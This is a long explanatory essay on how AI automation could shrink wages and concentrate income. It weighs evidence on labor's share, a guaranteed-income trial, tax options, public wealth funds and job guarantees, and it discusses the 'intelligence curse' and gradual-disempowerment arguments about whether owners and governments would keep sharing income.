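Income would then be distributed roughly as wealth is. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before taxes and transfers is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half holds about half of its wealth in real estate, mostly homes, and a modest house would gain little value from automation. Shares in companies would gain much more, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

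Poor countries could also lose their main route to growth. They have caught up by importing machines and know-how that make their plentiful labor more productive, and this would help much less if machines no longer needed workers.

### Reasons wages might last

People may go on paying for work because a person does it. A concert by human musicians is a different product from a perfect robot performance, at least to some listeners. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labor's share high. In his example, a consumer's satisfaction is

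10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give the consumer at most ten points of satisfaction and human services at most one, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the last. If she has one unit of each, human services take about 9% of her spending. If she still has one unit of human services, their share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten, because machine-made goods have become so cheap that she spends almost nothing on them.

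Trammell nevertheless thinks that labor's share will probably approach zero. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, land and patented products. People may never feel they have spent enough on armies, lawsuits and advertising, because each side wants more than its rival. People's time is also limited, so someone who would enjoy a human performance might skip it, even if it were free, if machine-made entertainment were much better. A few famous entertainers could earn most of the money that remained for human work, which would keep labor's share up without helping most workers. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American GDP, and their wage bill is less than 0.6%.

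*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* identifies kinds of work that might keep such a premium. Therapists and teachers offer another person's attention, craftspeople offer objects with a human history, and doctors and lawyers can be sued for their mistakes. Experiments support part of this, since people value the same artwork less when they believe AI had even a small part in it. But even if buyers pay a high price for verified human work, their demand may support only a few workers. Industrialization did not generally create a premium for craftsmen, and handloom weavers did not get one.

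Wages could also last because companies, professions and regulators adopt AI slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. AI might find new drugs much faster, for example, but companies would still have to test them in clinical trials that take years. The three researchers also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where anyone can check the answer, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

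Slow adoption is a good argument against a sudden collapse in wages, but a weaker one about where they would eventually settle. Clinical trials delay a drug, for example, but patients still buy it after approval. Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to remove unnecessary bottlenecks, which would speed up adoption. Delay would still be valuable if governments used it to set up another way to distribute income before wages failed.

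### The American labor share

In the third quarter of 2026, employee compensation, including benefits, made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the United States, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income also includes profits, rents, taxes on production and an allowance for worn-out equipment. It is much broader than market income, so the 49.6% is not directly comparable with the roughly three-quarters of market income that employees received around 1980.

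The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms and government when it calculates labor's share, and it adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. By this measure, labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

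Much of that fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Years earlier, the economist Brent Neiman and a co-author found that labor's share had dropped in most of the countries they studied, including Germany, Japan, China and India. The drop was generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest, and they concluded that companies were replacing workers with machines. If they are right, capital was already a better substitute for labor than the studies Trammell cites suggest, and AI would be speeding up an old trend.

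*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from ITIF, a think tank that favors new technology, attributes part of the decline to faster growth in other kinds of income. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, while rental income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, grew by 92%. That would point to a housing shortage rather than weak pay. But rental income is only a few percent of total income, so it can explain only a little of the decline.

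Labor's share has fallen because profits have grown faster than pay, so these figures don't mean that pay has fallen. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is an ordinary rate by postwar standards. The economy would probably be growing much faster if AI were already doing most of the work.

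### Young workers in exposed jobs

Job records can show effects that don't appear in national totals, because AI affects some occupations much more than others. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll data from ADP, which processes pay for many American firms. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do or help with.

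Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so AI had not caused widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

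Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. In jobs where AI mainly assists workers, employment was steady or rising, especially for experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at written knowledge, which is mostly what new graduates have, than at what people learn on the job. Base pay hardly changed.

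They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, though a degree may be what makes a young worker replaceable. It is also larger in the ADP data, which include few very small firms, than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so neither a technology slump nor expensive credit fully explains it.

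SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so any decline that began earlier in 2022 probably had another cause at first.

Comparing occupations also limits what such studies can detect. If AI raised hiring in less exposed jobs by making the whole economy richer, the gap between them and more exposed jobs would widen even if no exposed worker were worse off. Much of the harm would not show up in the gap if AI reduced hiring everywhere.

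The American results look most like the middle case of Growiec and colleagues, in which AI replaces people in some tasks and makes others more valuable. The results cannot show whether AI will ever match the skills of the experienced workers who now gain from it. If it does, Restrepo's analysis implies that their pay would eventually fall to the cost of the computing that could replace them, and the fall would appear in payroll data before it appeared in national income.

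## Proposals for distributing income without wages

If pay fell to the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, most households would need another way to get a share of what the economy produces. The main proposals would give people cash, ownership of companies, computing power or guaranteed work. All of them need funding, but much of today's tax revenue would shrink along with wages.

### What a cash payment would cost

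Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of their means or whether they work. Recipients have a claim on the government's budget that is only as secure as the law behind it. Alaska's legislature pays far less than the formula in state law provides, and Iran let inflation erode most of its payment's value.

In late 2026, the United States has about 270 million adults and an annual GDP of about $32 trillion. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of GDP, or $16 trillion. Profits, rents, interest and self-employment earnings, together called capital income below, make up about a quarter, or $8 trillion. Part of this is payment for self-employed people's own work. The last quarter covers the wearing out of equipment and taxes on production.

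A payment of $1,000 a month to every adult would cost $3.24 trillion a year, which is 10% of GDP, 20% of current wages and 41% of capital income. A person living alone with no other income would still be below the official poverty line of about $16,000 a year.

Recipients would return much of this money in taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, put personal income at roughly 80% of GDP. A flat 12.7% tax on personal income would fund the payment, and an adult with an income of $95,000 would pay as much as she received. Most adults have lower incomes and would gain.

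The answer depends on whether AI raises output and on what happens to wages. The table holds the payment at $1,000 a month and the share taken by equipment and production taxes at a quarter of GDP. That share could rise because computer chips go out of date within a few years.

| | GDP ($ trillion) | Wages | Capital income | Cost as share of GDP | Share of wages | Share of capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
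| Today | 32 | 16 | 8 | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| Same output, half the wages | 32 | 8 | 16 | 10% | 41% | 20% |
| Twice the output, half the wages | 64 | 8 | 40 | 5% | 41% | 8% |
| Twice the output, no wages | 64 | 0 | 48 | 5% | – | 7% |

Replacing wages altogether is much harder. Employees' pay and benefits average about $59,000 a year per adult, including adults without jobs. Paying every adult that much would cost $16 trillion, twice today's capital income. If wages vanished and output did not grow, the payments would take two-thirds of capital income, and existing government spending would take most of the rest. If output doubled, the payments would take one-third. The country could therefore afford to replace wages after a large rise in output, but would struggle if wages fell before output rose.

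The cost falls in this way only if the payment stays fixed while other incomes grow. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment would become irrelevant in a growing economy, so they would tie it to output or capital income. A payment tied to output would cost a constant share of GDP.

### The OpenResearch trial

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest recent American study of a payment of this size. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, with household incomes of at most three times the poverty line. The researchers chose 1,000 of them at random to get $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 got $50 a month as the comparison group. Participants' household income had averaged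 about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

People who got $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and the share who had a job or were looking for one was 4.1 percentage points lower. Excluding the payment, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower, and the gap grew over the three years. Partners and other adults at home cut their work by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned 28 cents less.

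Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The study found no improvement in job quality and no significant rise in business creation or completed degrees, though younger participants may have studied somewhat more. Supporters often hope the security of cash payments will lead to such gains. Recipients who were out of work stayed out for 8.6 months on average, compared with 7.8 months in the comparison group. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

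Recipients spent most of the money on everyday living. A companion paper, *Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, reports that household spending rose by at least $300 a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. After correcting for probable underreporting, it estimates that each dollar received raised spending on everyday goods and services by 44 to 55 cents and on longer-lasting goods by 21 to 26 cents. Recipients had slightly more savings but also more debt, so their net worth hardly changed.

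This study provides good evidence about temporary payments in an economy with plenty of jobs, but little about a society without wages. Recipients could still work, and most did. They also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. Private donors and a public research grant paid for the study, so it required no tax increase. Its 1,000 recipients were spread across two large regions, so the payments could not affect rents or wages there.

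The drop in work lowers output today, but it would not if AI could do the same jobs. It would still be unclear whether the payments would continue and whether people could live well without jobs, and a three-year trial among people who mostly had jobs cannot test either.

### What to tax as wages shrink

The economists Korinek and Lockwood divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI does most work but people still consume most of what it produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

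Taxes on labor lose their power early in this process. In their model, the most that a labor tax can raise is

maximum revenue as share of output = s / (1 + ε · s)

The most a tax on wages can raise depends on labor's share of output and on how strongly people's hours of work respond to pay after tax. If that elasticity is 0.5, a common assumption, a wage tax can raise at most 40% of output when labor's share is 50%, and at most 9.5% when labor's share is 10%. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of GDP. If labor's share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much, even at a rate of almost 90%.

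For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on consumption. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. Suppose the tax adds 25% to all prices. A worker who earns $100 can then buy $80 worth of goods, as she could under a 20% wage tax. An heir who spends $100 of an inheritance also gets $80 worth, although a wage tax would not have applied to him. Because the rate is the same every year, the tax gives neither of them a reason to spend sooner. A tax on investment income penalizes saving, so it discourages people from building up the capital the economy needs.

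Consumption in the United States is about two-thirds of GDP, so a 15% tax on all of it would fund $1,000 a month for every adult if people did not change their spending. Evasion and unpaid work at home limit how high the rate can go. A high tax on dishwashers, for instance, leads more people to wash dishes by hand.

But a consumption tax collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything they earn. In theory the government loses nothing by waiting, because the untaxed wealth grows and yields more tax when it is spent. In the meantime, however, the owners control that wealth and can use it to lobby against the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's second stage therefore matters even if AI systems never have purposes of their own.

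For that stage they propose taxing AI capital directly, and they compare the problem to harvesting. Taking too much slows the growth of the stock, and taking too little gives people no benefit from it. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital each year. If the capital returns 20% a year and people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11%.

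Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad or make less of it. But land and other natural resources receive less than 5% of income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Even a 100% tax would raise at most $1.6 trillion, about half the cost of $1,000 a month, though that share of income could grow if AI made land scarcer.

The effects of taxing AI depend on what governments tax. A tax on the chips that businesses use would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep it for the second stage. They favor taxing the AI services that consumers buy, which governments could add to existing sales taxes. Many proposals would tax tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to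 the government. If that revenue were $200 billion a year, each American adult would receive about $22.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change to the introduction of the welfare state, the income tax and the value added tax. Each followed a major shift in the economy, sometimes after a delay. A delay would be more dangerous this time if tax revenue fell while more people needed public services.

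### Which policies would still work under full automation

Growiec and colleagues tested the main proposals in their model, in which full automation makes chips, robots and other physical capital the scarce input and gives their owners nearly all income. In the model, a policy reduces inequality to the extent that it redistributes that income. In the table, the government pays out the revenue from each tax equally as a UBI.

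| Policy | Lasting effect on income inequality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Spreads ownership of the scarce input |
| Tax on capital, including computing and robots | Lower | Collects income from the scarce input |
| Sale of permits to build computing and robots | Lower | Works like a capital tax, collected in advance |
| Consumption tax | Somewhat lower | Taxes everyone's spending, not only that of capital owners |
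| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | Taxes things that physical capital needs |
| Tax on tokens | No change | AI software earns a shrinking share of income |

A token tax would work at first, since few people own AI companies, but it would raise less money as competition drove down the earnings of their software. Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes as a form of consumption tax, which is consistent with this because the price a consumer pays for an AI service also covers chips and electricity. A tax on that full price would keep raising money for longer than a tax on the software's earnings alone.

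The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that countries cap the total production of robots and computing and auction permits to build them. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on profits.

A capital tax high enough to take all capital income would leave people with the same incomes as equal ownership would, but Growiec and colleagues expect equal ownership to be more durable. Under a tax, a small group keeps the assets and has a strong incentive to hide income, move it abroad and lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than profits. The paper's model leaves out politics and how owners would respond to very high taxes, so it is better at showing which policies could work than which would last.

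### Shares in companies

Universal basic capital (UBC) would give everyone ownership of income-producing assets. Individuals could hold the assets themselves, or a public wealth fund could hold them for everyone and pay dividends. Because the income comes from profits, it would rise as capital earns more, without new legislation.

Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to buy or sell the shares. Otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again, as it did in Russia when families sold their privatization vouchers for a few dollars. But a share that nobody can sell is less like ordinary property, because its value depends on rules that a government can change.

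Korinek and Lockwood also value shares as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay modest dividends and people still have their wages. If AI takes over most work, the dividends grow just as wages and wage taxes fall. The insurance works only if the fund owns the shares before AI takes over, while they are still cheap. A government can buy them at market prices, which takes money, or seize them, which may frighten investors who expect it to happen again.

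The largest proposal is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 to take half of the largest American AI companies for the public. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the stake would be worth about $7 trillion and that a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that money would also go to housing and other public needs. In July, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported a poll in which most Americans supported making AI companies hand over half their stock.

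The bill's dividend would be far too small to replace wages. At a 5% payout, a fund would need about $65 trillion to pay every adult $1,000 a month, more than nine times the $7 trillion the bill envisages. The $7 trillion is an estimate based on what investors now expect AI companies to earn, and it could fall if they earn less.

AI companies have also published proposals. In October 2025 Anthropic released a list of policy ideas it had gathered from economists, including token taxes and, if job losses are severe, public wealth funds that own stakes in AI. OpenAI released its own ideas on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says they are meant to start a debate before superintelligence arrives. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The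 Intelligence Age* describes one of them, a Public Wealth Fund for all citizens, including those who own no investments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be making such offers as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that pays its citizens out of AI profits would have less reason to regulate the companies strictly and more reason to rescue them. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance funds like Norway's and Alaska's. Those funds invest oil money around the world, while a fund made up of a few AI companies would depend on their success.

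Another problem, which follows from Growiec and colleagues' model, is that a fund that owns only the companies developing AI models would miss most of the income if competition drives down the earnings of AI software. The fund would also need to own chips, robots and power plants, and the simplest way to do that is to own a share of the whole economy.

In July 2025 the US Congress took a small step toward individual ownership by creating "Trump accounts", which invest $1,000 in the stock market for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents added the maximum every year would have roughly $140,000. The accounts therefore give every eligible child some capital without making ownership much more equal. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026),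 the British member of Parliament Liam Byrne calls for a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns.

### Computing power

Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of the computing power that runs advanced AI, to use, sell or give away. An AI company or a government with its own data centers would have to supply it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues more modestly in its 2026 paper for broad access to AI, which it considers as basic to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity.

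Recipients would earn little by using their computing themselves in a fully automated economy. If anyone can ask an AI system to design a house, few people will pay someone else to ask for them. Most recipients would have to sell their computing to pay for food and rent, so its price would determine their income.

That price depends on what people receive. A fixed number of tokens would probably lose value as AI became cheaper. A fixed share of the world's chips would be worth more as the economy grew, because it would be a claim on the scarce input. This second version is a form of UBC, but people would have to find buyers for their share every month. A company that supplied the computing could also change the terms or cut off individual users.

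### Guaranteed jobs

Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work and cannot find it, usually at a fixed wage. The program pays only people who take these jobs, so it costs much less than a UBI while most people still have ordinary jobs. If each job cost $50,000 a year, including materials and supervision, jobs for 30 million Americans would cost $1.5 trillion, or about 5% of today's GDP. Jobs for 100 million would cost $5 trillion, or about 16%.

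In 2005, India passed a law promising every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, but participating households typically got about 50, and the government often paid them late. Starting in 2020, a smaller program in Gramatneusiedl, a town near Vienna, offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more income security, more structure in their day and more social contact.

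These benefits are the best argument for guaranteed jobs in a society that no longer needs the work. Korinek and Lockwood cite a model in which paying people only if they work makes sense if work benefits others, for example by keeping a society stable, or if people underestimate how much the routine of a job helps them. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the same money and choosing whether to work. The result in Gramatneusiedl does not settle this, because participants may have valued being like their neighbors, who also had jobs.

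A guaranteed job would not restore workers' bargaining power, because a strike would stop only work that the government had created to provide jobs. Officials would also gain power over people whose income depended on their approval.

OpenAI has proposed trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, which would share out the remaining work instead. If workers produced no more per hour, each hour of their work would cost employers 25% more, giving employers more reason to replace them with AI. The idea is therefore better suited to an economy in which AI makes workers more productive than to one in which it replaces them.

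### Countries that own little AI

Most countries have no leading AI company. Growiec and colleagues show that when foreigners own part of a country's capital and AI, the income from that part goes abroad. Suppose a country produces $100 billion, of which $80 billion is capital income, and foreigners own half the capital. Residents receive $60 billion, including $40 billion of capital income, which is all that a UBC program could share out. Incomes within the country might become more equal, but only because the country had become poorer.

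Such a country could still tax land, data centers and robots inside its borders, whoever owned them, and it could tax what residents spend on foreign AI services. Owners might respond by building elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal to base companies' contributions to a capital fund on their sales in each country, so companies could not avoid contributing by moving their headquarters.

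Powerful countries may resist even taxes on sales. Canada planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, then dropped it in June 2025 after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country with savings could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund already does, but poor countries have little to invest.

The national proposals would do nothing for people abroad. If the Sanders bill's yearly dividend of about $350 billion were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43. Governments have shown little willingness to share on that scale. More than fifty years ago, rich countries accepted a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but on average they give about half of that or less. Poor countries could therefore lose wage income without gaining a claim on the income that replaced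 it.

### Should markets for goods stay?

People who live on dividends or a UBI could still buy what they need in markets, as pensioners do now. Someone might instead argue that a sufficiently capable AI could plan production and deliver goods directly. Hayek objected that the knowledge needed for central planning is scattered among millions of people and that no central board could collect or use it.

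Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both parts of this objection. It can turn what people know from experience into data that travels, and it can process far more data than a person can. They model a company with a headquarters and N local managers. Managers who own their shops try harder, because they would keep something if they left the company. Headquarters can coordinate the shops if it owns them, but it can keep track of only K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more efficient whenever

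λ > (N / K) · (1 + α · (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the shops, and α is the share of that effort's value she could get on her own. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of 50 of them, coordination must triple the value of effort for this condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, an increase of about 50% is enough.

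Retailers moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and decided centrally what each one would stock.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also spread knowledge outward from the center. He notes that much of a franchise's expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, so AI could let a café owner do without the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports broad conclusions about command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because machines still handle rare situations badly and people may want human judges or doctors, but they expect such cases to become less important.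 Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether many people can run advanced AI cheaply or only a few companies can.

Even if AI centralizes decisions within companies, an economy run from one center would lack the competition those companies face. When Walmart's system stocks the wrong things, customers can shop elsewhere, and the company can see the mistake in its lost sales. A single planner would have to learn what people want by predicting it or asking them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may never learn human preferences perfectly. People reveal those preferences when they spend their own money, without having to explain them.

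Markets also protect recipients from whoever pays them. A person with cash can buy food from many sellers, including ones the government dislikes. Chinese villagers who depended on communal kitchens in 1959 had no other source of food when the kitchens ran out. This protection works only if income is widely shared, since people without money have no influence on prices, and if ownership of the companies that sell necessities is not too concentrated.

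## Whether owners and governments would share income they no longer need workers to produce

Every scheme for replacing wages requires the owners of AI companies, chips and robots, or the governments that tax them, to hand over income. In the past, rulers and employers often shared income because they needed people. AI could remove that need just as most households come to depend on shared income.

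### What rulers have needed from people

Governments have needed ordinary people mainly to work, pay taxes and fight. English peasants used the labor shortage after the Black Death to escape serfdom. Rich countries still depend heavily on taxes on pay. Mass conscription strengthened workers' case for the vote and for taxing the rich. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence on ordinary people made states more responsive to them, for instance by pushing states to open schools and extend political rights.

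AI could weaken all of these needs. A government could fund itself by taxing the companies that run AI systems. Drones and automated surveillance could replace many soldiers and police officers, who limit what rulers can do because they can refuse orders. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 forum post, concludes that strikes would become pointless because nobody would want the labor, and revolts would become pointless because robots would not hesitate to shoot.

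But rulers have often treated people very badly even while depending on them. Prussian and Polish lords imposed serfdom because labor was scarce, and Stalin's government let millions of peasants starve though it needed their grain. Being needed has helped people mainly where they could withhold what rulers wanted. AI would therefore take away a source of bargaining power that people have only sometimes managed to use.

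### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) develop this worry in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organizations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has good reason to pay for schools, courts and roads. With transformative AI, that spending would bring no economic return. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody in power would profit from funding the schools.

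The name comes from the resource curse, and Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people in their ministries and armies. Even so, some oil states treat their people far better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would frighten a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones, so they think escaping the curse probably requires democracy.

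They also expect countries that share income generously to lose out to their rivals. Their essay on the social contract uses ancient weapons as an example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of men, and power spread. A country that paid its citizens while its rivals put everything into AI might similarly fall behind. This part of the argument is less convincing, because rich countries spend around a fifth of GDP on social programs without losing out to less generous rivals. However, some of that spending is justified by keeping workers productive, and that reason would disappear if workers were no longer needed.

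Drago and Laine propose defenses against AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks, so that governments have less reason to centralize control of AI after a disaster. They would also spread AI tools that make people more productive, to keep human work valuable for longer, though they admit that helping people compete with AI is only a temporary fix. They would strengthen courts, legislatures and anti-corruption laws, and ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They also want governments to prepare a public wealth fund, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, before anyone has to rely on it.

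Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that building tools to help people earn more would delay the problem for long. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he notes that companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, which could also speed up AI progress. He would rather give everyone an AI adviser that is loyal to them and could, for instance, warn them when voters were losing control of their government. A commenter replied that an adviser cannot help a worker who has nothing left to bargain with. People would therefore need the advisers while they still had votes, savings and jobs to use.

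### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. As AI replaces people, the systems could drift away from human interests even if every AI did what its owner asked and nobody planned to seize power.

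Households could lose economic power in relative or absolute terms. In a relative loss, people might live comfortably on dividends or a UBI while their spending directed less and less of the economy, until most output went to things like data centers that served AI operations. In an absolute loss, companies run by AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many households could not afford food or housing even though the economy appeared rich. Barnett's warning about wages below subsistence rests on the same scarcity, which would also threaten people living on a fixed payment.

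Taxes and transfers would support people's incomes but could worsen their loss of power. People who pay little tax and live on government payments have less influence over the government, which gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would depend on the state to keep serving their interests just as its reasons to do so weakened.

Their proposals include measuring AI's share of GDP, restricting what AI systems may own, taxing AI revenue progressively and improving democratic procedures. They expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies and countries, the more reason they have to evade it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

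*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Greenblatt accepts that AI may advance quickly but doubts that the loss of economic value would by itself cause mass starvation or disempower everyone. He finds it quite plausible, however, that power would become concentrated in a smaller group. This would still threaten household incomes, since the group could decide what everyone else received.

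### Could wealth held before automation fix social positions?

Laine argued in an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI would entrench whoever was already powerful. *The Intelligence Curse* explains that rich people now struggle to turn money into results because talented people are scarce, hard to recognize and not always willing to work for money. Once an AI can be a brilliant researcher, anyone with enough money could buy copies of it. People without money could no longer rise by working or starting a company, because AI would do both better.

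Suppose one person has $1 million and another has $10,000 when AI takes over all work. If both invest everything and their wealth grows a hundredfold, they have $100 million and $1 million. The second person is rich by today's standards, but the first is still 100 times richer, and the second person could not close the gap by working or starting a business. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal Norway in which everyone lives well but nobody's children can change their place in society. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy descends from people who owned AI shares at the right time.

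Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives several reasons why people's relative wealth might still change. Rich families may divide their fortunes among many children. People may also save at different rates, which would matter enormously if returns were very high. In its deliberately extreme example, wealth grows a thousandfold in a year, so someone who invests half of a $50,000 UBI ends the year with $25 million. Voters could also tax wealth. If the government took 3% of all wealth each year and divided it equally, and everyone saved their share, a fortune's lead over the average would halve in about 23 years.

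History gives some support to both sides. Kulveit and colleagues note that English landowners lost much of their power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. But the industrialists rose by founding companies, a route that Laine expects AI to close. Former slaveholders' families in the American South lost much of their wealth but regained their position within two generations, partly through connections. If work stopped paying, people would probably find it harder to move up or down, but a tax could make it easier. Whether their positions became permanent would depend on who controlled the government.

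### Reasons to expect sharing

People who are less worried expect voters, abundance, existing law or early ownership to protect households. The historical record contains cases on both sides.

| Reason for optimism | A case in favor | A case against |
|---|---|---|
| Voters keep the vote | 83% of Alaskan voters opposed spending their fund's earnings on government in 1999 | Southern states took the vote from most Black citizens by the early twentieth century |
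| High output makes sharing cheap | Rich countries more than doubled social spending as a share of GDP between 1960 and 2000 | Qatar gives the migrants who make up most of its population no share of its gas and oil income |
| Laws protect people who do not work | Public transfers supply about 80% of older Austrians' income | English and Welsh poor relief fell by more than a third within three years of the New Poor Law |
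| Ownership can spread in advance | Japanese tenants kept the farms they gained after 1947 | Soviet peasants lost their land after about twelve years |

A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* argued that the vote has power because owners depend on the state too. Most of a rich person's wealth is legal titles, which have value only because courts and police uphold them. A democracy controls the police and army as well as the tax office, so citizens who live on taxes are not relying on owners' kindness. Another commenter replied that overthrowing a government now takes many people, some of whom might reveal the plan, whereas one person commanding an AI army could act alone. Both points are right, so the value of the vote would depend heavily on whether any single official could command automated forces.

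Abundance would make it easier to be generous, because a fixed universal basic income would take a smaller share of a larger output. But Drago and Laine argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. Rich countries' small foreign aid budgets support their argument.

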